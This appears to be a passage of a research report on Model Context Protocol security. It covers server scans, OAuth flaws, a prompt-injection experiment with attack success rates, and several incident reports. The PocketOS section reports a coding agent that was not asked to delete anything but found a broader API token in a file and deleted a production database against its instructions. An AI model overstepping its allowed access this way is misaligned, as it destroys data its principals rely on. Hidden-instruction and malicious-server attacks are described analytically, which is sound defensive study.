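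Losing backward compatibility was therefore a major drawback of the proposal, but Anthropic did not give that as its reason for declining. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the client's configuration is trustworthy, and that each application's developer is responsible for protecting it. OX Security reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected". The project later clarified its position in its security policy. A summary of that document, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, states that a client and its local server may run with the same privileges, and that the kits do not protect either from the other.

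The security company ARMO also disputes OX Security's description of the problem. It notes that Jupyter, a popular tool for data analysis, has started programs from configuration files since about 2015. It also describes a feature of some code editors that can run a command when a user opens a folder. ARMO considers this feature worse than MCP's design because MCP requires the user to approve each server and restart the client.

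The disagreement depends largely on who can edit the configuration. If only the computer's owner can, Anthropic's assumption is reasonable, since the owner can already run any program. But OX Security's cases include products in which visitors to a web page could change the configuration, and a code editor in which text read by the language model could change it. The developers of each product can fix it themselves, but OX Security listed only three of the ten vulnerabilities as patched when it published its findings. A change to the kits could have protected many products at once, but it would have broken local servers that were already in use.

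Some measures are less disruptive. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) reports that the November 2025 version already called for clients to obtain explicit consent before installing or running a local server. bdtechtalks also suggests a mandatory setting that developers would have to turn on before a product could build launch commands from changing input. This would help security teams find such products, but it would not make the commands safe.

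MCP has no newer, protected launch method for the existing one to bypass, so the existing one is not a legacy route. If the maintainers added manifests but kept free-form commands for old servers, those commands could become one.

### Comparison with the older protocols

Dual-era clients on the automatic setting resemble the browsers in the POODLE case because both may try an older version after a newer one fails, but the MCP rules allow this in fewer cases. The TypeScript kit does not fall back when a remote connection times out, so an outsider who discards its test message will make the connection fail. It does fall back when a local connection times out, but those messages pass between two processes on the same computer and do not cross a network.

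MCP's compatibility rules have no equivalent of the fallback signal that browsers used to tell a server they were retrying with an older version of TLS. A dual-era MCP server chooses between the older and newer styles based only on how the client opens the connection. The lack of a signal would matter for security if an attacker could cause the fallback and then exploit a weakness that exists only in the older style. In the TypeScript kit, the authorisation checks work with both styles, so they do not create such a weakness.

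An MCP client chooses a registration method based on the metadata a sign-in service advertises, much as a browser chose its encryption based on a server's reply. Unlike that reply, the metadata is protected in transit by TLS, the web encryption that the November 2025 MCP rules require sign-in services to use. MCP relies on this protection and does not add its own confirmation at the end.

The TypeScript kit's remote servers accept legacy clients by default, and both legacy and modern clients reach the same tools. If an operator applies an agent control only to modern requests, a caller can avoid it by sending a legacy request, much like using an old sign-in route that an operator has left open. The operator can prevent this by applying the control to both kinds of request or by configuring the server to reject legacy ones.

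Neither MCP's specifications nor the studies by Bucknall and colleagues and by OX Security report a forced downgrade from one MCP version to another. The closest case among the ten vulnerabilities OX Security reports is a patched flaw in DocsGPT, an open-source assistant for searching documents. OX Security labels it "MITM transport-type substitution", meaning that an attacker between two parties changes the type of connection they use. This resembles a forced downgrade, but the label concerns how the product connects to servers, not which version of MCP it uses.

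Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could accumulate security problems as early internet protocols did, because each change becomes harder as more people depend on the existing design. They say they have not shown that MCP has accumulated such problems today, and they call for empirical studies of the software in use.

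## Measurements of deployed servers and protocol software

Several studies of MCP software in use appeared in 2025 and 2026. Researchers scanned servers on the public internet, checked the code of the official software development kits, ran attacks in a laboratory and surveyed companies. Many of the percentages they reported describe a narrower group than they first appear to.

### How many servers ask for credentials

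Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index internet-connected services to find 28,715 addresses that might host an MCP server. They sent each address the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. When they checked 100 of these by hand, all but one were MCP servers.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. Another 2,312 (29.00%) relied on static keys or tokens, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

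Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, of unstated size, and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The share of servers that expose something valuable is therefore probably much smaller than the 40.55% that lack authentication, but nobody has measured it.

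The figure is also weak evidence about backward compatibility. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so many of these servers may never have had an access control that an older route could bypass.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, collected servers from eleven sources in July 2026 and found that 91.8% of the 414 tested had no OAuth. Servers that use static keys also have no OAuth, so the comparable figure from the scan by Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, not 40.55%. Selection may explain some of the remaining difference, because Padilla tested servers as an outsider without credentials would, which is easier on servers that don't ask for any. Servers also disappear quickly, and 41.6% of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one run were gone three days later.

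Smithery, a directory that also hosts MCP servers, puts all the servers it hosts behind its own OAuth sign-in. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) found that none of these servers were open, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. Sohail attributes the difference to the platform's default rather than to the care of individual operators. The detailed checks covered only seven open servers, but the result suggests that a hosting platform can introduce a control for many operators at once, as Microsoft did when it shut off basic authentication for email.

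### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether OAuth was configured securely on the servers that used it. Each test needed a registered client, and registering by hand with every service would have taken too long, so they tested only servers that offered dynamic client registration, the automatic method that MCP's maintainers deprecated in July 2026. Several other exclusions reduced the group to 119 servers.

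| Step | Servers |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Excluded: duplicates of other servers | 387 |
| Excluded: strict company access controls | 316 |
| Excluded: connection or other technical failures | 207 |
| Excluded: registration did not exist in practice | 50 |
| Excluded: needed no authentication after all | 32 |
| Excluded: sign-in finished without any action by the user | 7 |
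| Tested | 119 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues' detection tool raised 379 alerts, and they rejected 54 after manual review, which leaves the 325 flaws they report. However, their counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335.

Flaws in dynamic registration affected 115 servers, or 96.6%. On 114 of these, an unknown program could register with any return address. An attacker could register their own address and then persuade a user to approve a sign-in, and the service would send the temporary code to the attacker. Seven of the researchers' nine entries in the public register of vulnerabilities concern this flaw.

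The 96.6% rate comes from 119 servers that the researchers chose because they offered dynamic registration. More than half of the OAuth servers did not advertise it, so the rate does not describe OAuth servers in general. Even if it held for all 1,118 servers that did, the affected servers would make up only about 44% of those with OAuth. The tested servers may also be less secure than average, because the researchers could not test the 316 servers behind strict company controls.

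Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the 119 also accepted client metadata documents, the newer and better way to register. Some operators may have kept dynamic registration alongside it, while others may have had no other automatic method. The researchers suspect that operators use dynamic registration for convenience, since ready-made OAuth software often includes it.

The results on PKCE, the protection based on a one-time secret, are more directly relevant to old routes. MCP has required PKCE since March 2025. Yet on 81 of the 119 servers (68.1%), the sign-in service accepted requests without PKCE or with a weaker variant that sends the secret unscrambled. On another 12 servers, the sign-in service required PKCE from the agent's application, but the MCP server didn't use PKCE when signing in to the service behind it.

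Ordinary OAuth services have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, who found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Of the providers that supported PKCE, 43% allowed a downgrade. The weakness therefore existed before MCP, but the two rates have different bases, so comparing them does not show that MCP servers are worse.

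The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. They found that many services would accept a sign-in without the newer protection, but their tests do not show whether any real caller had signed in that way.

### Old protocol versions that still work

The July 2026 version of MCP replaced the opening handshake with a new style of request. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured how many servers had adopted it. They drew 1,000 entries at random from the official MCP registry. On 24 October and 24 November, they sent each server one new-style request and one old handshake, both without credentials.

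| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted only the old style | 499 | 400 |
| Accepted both styles | 98 | 123 |
| Accepted only the new style | 29 | 26 |
| Asked for credentials, so the style was not visible | 292 | 275 |
| Could not be reached | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among servers whose style was visible, the share that accepted only the old style fell from 79.7% in October to 72.9% in November. Connection failures at a single host caused part of this fall by removing 46 old-style servers from the November count. Without that host, the October share would have been 78.1%.

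Wang and colleagues could track 422 servers that accepted only the old style in October and whose style could still be determined in November. By then, 27 of them had added the new style and none had dropped the old one. The count of 27 may overstate the change, because 16 of those servers were on one domain and 17 had refused a new-style request in October because it lacked credentials, so those 17 may already have supported the new style.

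None of the 98 servers that accepted both styles in October had switched to the new style alone by November. In an August 2026 preprint summarised by Wang and colleagues, Sunkavalli found the new style on only 3 of 188 servers. The samples differ too much to calculate a growth rate, but old-style servers were the majority in both.

Some servers were several versions behind. In November, 523 servers completed the old handshake. The researchers' client requested the November 2025 version, but 185 of the servers replied with an earlier one. Seventeen of those selected the first version, from 2024, which had no authorisation framework. These 17 servers may still restrict access, because an operator can add controls that the protocol doesn't specify.

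In October, 37 servers refused the modern request because it lacked credentials but accepted the old handshake from the same client. This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a legacy route. However, the handshake only opens a connection. It does not run a tool or return a user's data, and a server can still ask for credentials at the next step. Wang and colleagues did not try to use any tools. They treat these cases as a limit on what they could observe, since the servers might have responded differently to a modern request with credentials.

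They recommend that clients remain able to fall back to the old handshake, because a client without it could not connect to most of the servers whose handshake style they could determine. Clients have also been slow to change. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that only 27.9% of MCP clients supported the newer way of sending messages to remote servers. The older way, HTTP+SSE, was still widely used after its deprecation.

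### Rules missing from the official kits

Many developers build MCP software with an official kit, so a gap in one kit can affect many products. Yang and colleagues checked ten official kits, each for a different programming language, against the 275 clauses they had identified in the 2025 specification. They used a program to extract each kit's function calls and the conditions that trigger them, then used a language model to judge from the relevant code whether the kit implemented each clause.

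The tool made 2,750 checks, which cost $542 and produced 1,270 apparent omissions. Human reviewers examined 400 of the verdicts. They agreed with 86% of the reported omissions, but only 65% of those for the Python kit. They also found that 13.5% of the clauses the tool had passed were missing.

Yang and colleagues counted an omission as exploitable if it would let an attacker control the content or timing of a message. A second process using a language model applied this test and labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions exploitable.

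The filter passes 99.6% of cases, so it doesn't separate risks from harmless gaps. Most MCP clauses concern what a program sends or when it sends it, so almost any omission meets the test. If 14% of the reported omissions were false alarms, as the reviewers' results suggest, about 180 of the 1,270 were not omissions, but the filter rejected only five. Well over a hundred of the "exploitable" omissions therefore probably do not exist.

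The individual cases vary widely in seriousness:

- The Python kit's client did not check that an access token came from the right sign-in service before sending it to a server. A token meant for one server could therefore reach another. The kit's maintainers gave this report their highest priority.
- The Python kit had no setting to limit how often one program sends another a "ping", a message that checks whether the other is still there. An attacker could try to overload a program with pings. The maintainers gave this report a low priority.
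- The Python kit did not automatically notify clients when a server changed its list of tools. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could use this silence to slip harmful instructions into a tool's description.

The argument about missing notices assumes that the attacker controls the server, but such an attacker could leave out the notice even if the kit normally sent one. MCP's security team confirmed the report but described the notice as "a best practice".

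Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20. They marked five as high priority and closed five others as duplicates of planned work on conformance tests, which check whether software follows the specification. These responses support the finding that rules were missing, but they are weaker evidence that the gaps were dangerous, because the public reports described each problem as a missing feature and left out exploitation methods to avoid helping attackers. Twenty of the 26 reports concerned the Python kit, so the acknowledgment rate cannot be applied to all ten kits.

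The researchers attribute the omissions mainly to the specification's many optional clauses. Their own counts do not support this explanation.

| Type of clause | Clauses | Checks across ten kits | Omissions | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 59 | 590 | 275 | 47% |
| Optional or conditional | 216 | 2,160 | 995 | 46% |

Yang and colleagues report a total of 1,015 omissions of optional and conditional clauses, but their figures for the ten kits add up to 995, which also fits the overall total of 1,270. By this count, kit developers left out compulsory clauses at about the same rate as optional ones. Kits differed much more, from 80 omissions in the Go kit to 211 in the PHP kit. Unfinished kits therefore explain the pattern better than optional wording does.

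The study offers little evidence about old versions. Yang and colleagues examined only one version of the specification and did not separate out the clauses that exist to support older software. None of the three cases above depends on an old program. Yang and colleagues recommend making the most important optional clauses compulsory. Conformance tests might achieve more, since the kits already omit many compulsory ones, and the maintainers have invited the researchers to contribute to the tests.

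### A new protection that still accepts old servers

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) designed a security extension for MCP that can work alongside older servers. They first tested whether MCP itself makes prompt injection more likely to succeed.

The researchers ran 847 attack scenarios, 710 from two existing sets of tests and 137 new ones aimed at MCP. They used four ordinary servers, for files, code, databases and Slack messages, and a fifth that they built to behave maliciously. The three language models dated from 2024, so the success rates do not describe current agents.

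For comparison, Maloyan and Namiot connected equivalent tools directly to the models, without MCP. They kept the malicious text the same and matched the network delay. They later repeated the MCP tests with their extension, AttestMCP.

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with MCP and AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in content the agent retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
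| Instructions hidden in a tool's reply | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack that spreads from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Malicious request from a server to the client's model | No equivalent | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The last type of attack uses an MCP feature called sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's language model. A malicious server could disguise its request as one from the user.

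Maloyan and Namiot summarise these results as an increase of "23–41%", but the figures are percentage points and the range leaves out the smallest increase, 16.6 points. The overall comparison is also uncertain because the two rates may cover different attacks, as sampling attacks have no equivalent without MCP.

Each of the three attacks that allow a direct comparison succeeded more often with MCP than with directly connected tools. The experiment does not show which part of MCP caused this. The absence of barriers between tools is not unique to MCP, since directly connected tools also feed their output into the same model. The comparison also does not measure the effect of backward compatibility, because neither setup used an older version of MCP.

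Under AttestMCP, each server presents a certificate stating which kinds of function it may offer and attaches a code to its messages to prove who sent them. The client labels requests that come from a server so that they cannot pass as the user's. Data may move between servers only with the user's permission.

The extension added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the result of the certificate check. This is small compared with the half a second to two seconds that a language model typically takes to respond.

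The greater drawback is that the agent can no longer complete some tasks. Maloyan and Namiot measured this loss at different levels of isolation between servers.

| Isolation between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each transfer of data | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The paper describes user approval as AttestMCP's default, but the attack success rate it reports for AttestMCP, 8.7%, matches the setting that blocks all transfers. If the final test used that setting, the protection also prevented about a third of the tasks from being completed. If it used the default, the attack success rate should have been closer to 31.7%. The results don't show that users can have both the low attack rate and the high completion rate.

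To support gradual adoption, AttestMCP has three modes for servers without certificates. The permissive mode, the default during migration, accepts them with a warning. Of the other two, one asks the user to confirm the connection and the other refuses it. Once a server has presented valid credentials, the client records this and warns the user if they are missing later. The marker in TLS 1.3 similarly lets a browser detect when a connection does not use an expected newer version. AttestMCP's record does not help when a user first connects to a malicious server that has never had a certificate.

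Maloyan and Namiot warn that if most servers remain without certificates, users will stay in the permissive mode and lose the security benefit. They give no results for that mode or for an agent that uses old and new servers together, and they did not test attempts to bypass the extension. They assumed that users would read each permission request carefully, but they acknowledge that people may click "Allow" out of habit, which would make the extension less effective.

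The experiment suggests that developers can add protection to MCP with little loss of speed, at least when servers support it and users pay attention. It does not show how much protection would remain during a long transition while many servers still lack support.

### What companies report about their agents

Internet scans cannot reach servers on private company networks, so figures about agents there often come from surveys. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025 for its report *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

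Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Strata has a commercial interest in showing that existing identity systems are inadequate, though this doesn't mean the results are wrong.

In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that "nearly half" of organisations were extending identity models designed for people to their agents, but gives no exact figure. It also reports that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Both figures include plans, which matters because only 40% of organisations had agents in production at the time. Another 31% were running pilots or tests, and 19% planned to deploy within a year.

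On keeping a register of agents, the answers were:

| Agent registry | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Updated in real time | 21% |
| Not updated in real time | 32% |
| Planned within a year | 32% |
| None | 8% |

About half of the organisations therefore had some kind of registry, although most of these were not up to date at every moment.

The survey found that 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to "a human or system" in all their environments. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, an article on Techstrong.ai, reports that another 46% could do so in some environments. The published figures do not show how many could trace an action to a person, because the answer also counts tracing it to another system.

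Strata Identity, the survey's sponsor, states the figures more strongly than the survey does. It writes that 44% "use" static API keys, without mentioning plans to use them, and that 28% can trace actions to a "human sponsor". It also claims that nearly 80% of organisations deploying autonomous AI cannot tell in real time what their agents are doing or who is responsible for them. This claim appears to be based on the 21% that have a real-time registry of agents. But a registry doesn't necessarily record what agents do, and some of the organisations surveyed had not deployed any agents.

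Even a random sample of 285 respondents would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The Alliance does not describe its sample as random, and the answers are more than a year old. They roughly show what security staff believed about their organisations in late 2025, but do not establish how many companies rely on old sign-in methods today.

### Whether anyone uses the old routes

The scans and the survey both show that older or weaker sign-in methods remain common. Static keys protected 29% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found on the public internet, and 44% of organisations in the survey used or planned to use such keys for agents. Many services that support a newer protection or protocol version also accept requests without it. Zhou and colleagues found this for PKCE, and Wang and colleagues found servers that had added the new style of request without removing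 the old one.

None of these studies measured how often callers use an old route to avoid a newer control. Scans show what a server will accept from a researcher, but not what its regular callers send. Yang and colleagues analysed code rather than traffic, and Maloyan and Namiot carried out all the attacks themselves. The survey's respondents reported which methods they used, but not whether those methods bypassed other controls.

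To measure how often agents bypass a newer control through an older route, researchers would need an organisation that enforces the control but still allows access to the same data through the older route. They would have to count the calls on each route and determine which calls on the older route the control would have blocked. Only the operators of such systems have the necessary logs, and even these may lack enough detail, since services often record an agent's call as if the user had made it.

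## Incident and vulnerability reports

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's production database through an old interface that lacked a newer safeguard. Scans cannot show whether agents use old interfaces like this one. Three other reports, on a permission flaw in agent identities, a bug in an MCP adapter and a theft of OAuth tokens, are useful for comparison because none of these problems depended on a language model's decision.

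### PocketOS and Railway: what both sides accept

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments, and it stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion of PocketOS's production data to 24 April 2026. Crane, PocketOS's founder, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

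The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of disk storage. It found a static key (Railway calls these API tokens) in a file on the user's machine and sent Railway one request. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

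The two accounts also agree that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo it, while a person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

That difference was eight months old. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (August 2025) announced that deleted volumes would enter a 48-hour grace period, and made no exception for the API. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's support forum, explains that volumes deleted through the dashboard got the grace period, while the operation PocketOS's agent called still deleted volumes without one.

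This operation, which Railway calls a "legacy endpoint", belonged to the public API that Railway still offers. Railway's *Public API* describes that API as the one the dashboard uses.

### What they dispute

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had used the broadest kind. Railway's documentation partly supports both accounts.

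| Credential | What it reaches | Levels of permission described |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach | None |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None |
| Project token | One environment in one project | None |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Viewer, member or admin |

Customers could therefore limit where a static key worked, but PocketOS had created its key to add and remove web domains, and the documentation lists no static key that permits only that. A project token for the staging environment would have kept the agent out of production. But if PocketOS needed to manage production domains, a narrower token might still have reached the production volume. Abdelwahab concedes that the page where customers create tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work needed.

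Crane also claimed that Railway's MCP server, which the company was promoting to users of coding agents that week, had the same authorisation model. This appears to be wrong, since Abdelwahab describes a browser sign-in, short-lived tokens and a choice of projects at the consent screen. In the support thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee told a customer, brezzy1337, that OAuth tokens go through a scope check which personal API tokens "bypass". The customer's program had been refused permission to delete a service because it presented an OAuth token. The employee suggested either getting an administrator-level scope or creating a personal token, a static key that would avoid the narrower OAuth permission.

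The MCP server's fixed list of tools limits what an agent can do through that server. A coding agent that can also run commands and read files, as PocketOS's could, isn't confined to those tools, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection by writing that the list makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

The parties also gave different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that they had disappeared with the volume, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab said that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate offsite disaster copies. Railway restored the data, so some copy must have survived. But for more than 30 hours the company could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so apparently neither Crane nor the staff who first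 handled the case knew that it was.

It is harder to establish why the agent acted as it did. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its instructions against destructive actions. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model asked to explain a past action composes a plausible answer from the conversation, not a record of what led to the action. Railway confirms the request, but the rest of the account of the agent's behaviour comes from Crane. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

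### Recovery and repair

The deletion happened on a Friday. On Saturday, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact. Crane gives the same figure.

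According to *Changelog #0288* (2026), Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" cannot destroy data with one request. Railway also delays deleting backups.

The fix did not require changes to old software. A script that deletes volumes sends the same request as before, and only what Railway does afterwards is different. Unlike most repairs to web encryption, the fix neither required both ends to upgrade nor cut off old programs, because the missing protection concerned what happens after a request, not how a caller makes it. Railway could have closed the gap in August 2025 with little disruption to its customers.

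Crane wanted a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The advantage of a delay is that it doesn't depend on somebody reading a prompt carefully, though somebody must still notice within two days.

The repair also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a business's records soon afterwards to a command run inside the database, and asks for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that those safeguards did not apply because the volume was intact, and that without the customer's own backups there was nothing to restore.

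Account-wide tokens still exist. Railway's guidance for agents now recommends signing in through the browser and choosing the narrowest token that does the job, but an agent that finds a broader token can ignore this advice. Railway documents a similar gap in a newer control. Its *Access groups* page describes a feature that restricts which projects each workspace member can open. Workspace tokens belong to no member, so they still reach every project even when the feature is on. Railway tells administrators to review existing tokens when they enable the feature.

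### Whether it took an agent

This was a legacy route in the sense used here because the newer protection was in force while the older operation still worked on the same data. Nobody interfered with a connection to push the agent towards the weaker option. There is no sign that the agent knew about the delay or wanted to avoid it. It called the API because programs normally give Railway instructions that way.

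A person had already caused the same result. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had tried to remove one of two conflicting volumes through the API and deleted the one that held production data. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was permanent and that the API "bypasses this safeguard", so at least one employee knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. The thread doesn't show whether anyone looked for the offsite copies that were later used to recover PocketOS's data.

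Ordinary automation can also delete a volume by mistake. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, davidmreed reports that Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from a written configuration, deleted and recreated a service instead of importing it, and the attached volume was lost. The reply was that Railway could not recover data from user-initiated deletions, including those Terraform triggered.

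The missing delay was dangerous for any caller, so the 48-hour repair rightly applies to all of them. But a conventional script would not have reached the API the way this agent did. A script uses the key its developer gave it, and one written for a staging task would have stopped when that key failed. The agent looked for another key and used it for a purpose nobody had intended. A hurried engineer might do the same, but would probably know that a key for managing domains was not meant for deleting storage.

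Two assumptions in the theoretical argument failed here: that a confirmation in the interface is enough, and that a program with a credential behaves in a fixed way. Confirmation had already proved inadequate for people and scripts. Crane had chosen to leave a key for domain changes in a file. This was a modest risk while only programs with fixed behavior used the machine, but a much larger one once an agent could read every file and decide what to do with what it found.

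### Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role

Microsoft Entra ID gives agents a separate kind of identity, which is a special type of service principal, the directory entry for a program. Organisations can therefore apply their existing sign-in rules and reviews to agents. Microsoft also created the Agent ID Administrator role for staff who manage these identities, and documented it as limited to agent-related objects.

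Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that, despite the intended limit, anyone with the role could take control of ordinary service principals unrelated to agents and then sign in as them. The access an attacker gained depended on the service principal. Some can do very little, but in its demonstration Silverfort took over one with the highest administrative role in the directory.

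Silverfort, which sells identity security products, found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and had fully fixed it by 9 April. The role can no longer manage ownership of service principals that do not belong to agents. The fix took 39 days from the report, compared with three for the Azure AD Graph flaw, CVE-2025-55241. Silverfort published its findings on 23 April.

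Microsoft and Silverfort agree on what the role could do, but the cause is Silverfort's inference. Silverfort believes that Microsoft gave the role permission to change the owners of agent identities, and that the check behind this permission did not properly distinguish agent identities from other service principals. This is consistent with the role's inability to take over application objects, a related type of directory entry. These accounts include no explanation from Microsoft.

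Silverfort examined its customers' directories to estimate exposure. About 99% had at least one highly privileged service principal. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those directories had over 100. However, an attacker needed an account with the Agent ID Administrator role, which was not yet widely used.

The 99% figure counts organisations with something worth taking over. Silverfort gives no number for those where someone held the administrator's role. That number would be the better measure of exposure and was evidently much smaller. SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges* blurs the distinction by quoting Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, who takes the 99% figure to mean that the conditions for the attack existed in virtually every company using Entra ID. The headline is also misleading,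 because the flaw concerned that role and did not give agents any new power of their own.

None of the accounts reports that anyone exploited the flaw, but none rules it out. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, advises organisations to search their logs for suspicious changes made before the fix. Jacob Warner of the IT company Xcape complained to SC Media that Microsoft had fixed the flaw silently, so security teams were left to check past activity only after the disclosure. The relevant changes appeared in audit logs, but Silverfort warns that they looked like routine administration unless someone compared the role of the person making the change with the type of object they changed.

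This is a shared-component weakness, but the reverse of DROWN, where an old protocol endangered a new one. Microsoft's new role made an organisation's existing service principals less safe, even if the organisation had no agents and had only assigned the role to someone. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare became dangerous in much the same way.

The mistaken assumption was that a permission over one type of object would apply only to that type. This assumption did not concern autonomous callers, and a person or a simple script could have exploited the flaw equally well. Accidental exploitation was unlikely because the takeover required several deliberate actions.

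Reusing service principals made this mistake possible, but that alone does not make the design poor. A separate system for agents would have avoided this overlap, but it would have left organisations without their existing sign-in rules and monitoring. As Silverfort also concludes, anyone who builds a new identity type on an old one has to test whether the new type's permissions reach the older objects.

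### The mcp-remote adapter

Many early MCP clients could only start servers on the user's computer. A small open-source program called mcp-remote let them use remote servers. It runs locally, passes messages between the client and the remote server, and handles the OAuth sign-in.

In July 2025 the software security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. During sign-in, a remote server gives the client the address to send the user to. mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system without adequate checks, so a malicious server could supply an address that ran commands on the user's computer. JFrog found the flaw in versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

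News reports often mentioned that mcp-remote had more than 437,000 downloads, but that figure doesn't measure how many users were at risk. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and one person may install many versions. Users were in danger only if they connected to a hostile server or used an unprotected connection that someone else could alter. JFrog demonstrated the attack in its own tests and did not report any victims.

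The adapter existed to keep older clients useful, but the vulnerability was an ordinary bug in new code, which failed to check input from an untrusted source. A client with its own support for remote servers could have made the same error. The incident does not fit any of the three patterns of backward compatibility failure. The attacker did not force the client into a weaker mode, the client did not avoid a newer protection, and the old and new systems did not endanger each other through a shared key or permission.

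The adapter let clients without support for remote servers connect to them, but it also added another program that handled sign-in and ran with the user's own rights on the computer. Users whose clients later gained that support could remove the adapter. Others had to update it themselves, because fixing one remote server could not protect them from another that was hostile.

The attack required no action by the language model. The flaw was in the connection step, before the agent had used any tools, and a conventional program that relied on the adapter would have been equally exposed. A hurried person could contribute by adding an unfamiliar server without checking who ran it. The attack exploited the mistaken assumption that an address from a sign-in process must be safe to open.

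### Salesloft Drift

The incident that affected the most organisations involved Drift, and did not depend on an agent's judgement. Drift is a chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, markets it as an AI chat agent. Companies could connect Drift through OAuth to Salesforce, where many of them kept their sales and support records, and Drift held the tokens for those connections.

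Google's threat intelligence group reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen these tokens and used them from 8 to 18 August to copy data from Salesforce customers. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the copied records for further credentials, such as passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud, which people had typed into support requests. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a small number of mailboxes.

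Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, traced the theft to Salesloft's GitHub account, where Salesloft kept its code. The attackers had access to the account from March to June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. The published findings did not include how they first entered the GitHub account.

This was ordinary misuse of long-lasting access. The services treated whoever held a token as the program they had issued it to. A stolen token needed no password or second factor, because an employee had completed those steps when connecting the product. OAuth was the recommended method, not a legacy one, and a company that had retired every password and static key would have been exposed in the same way if it had connected Drift.

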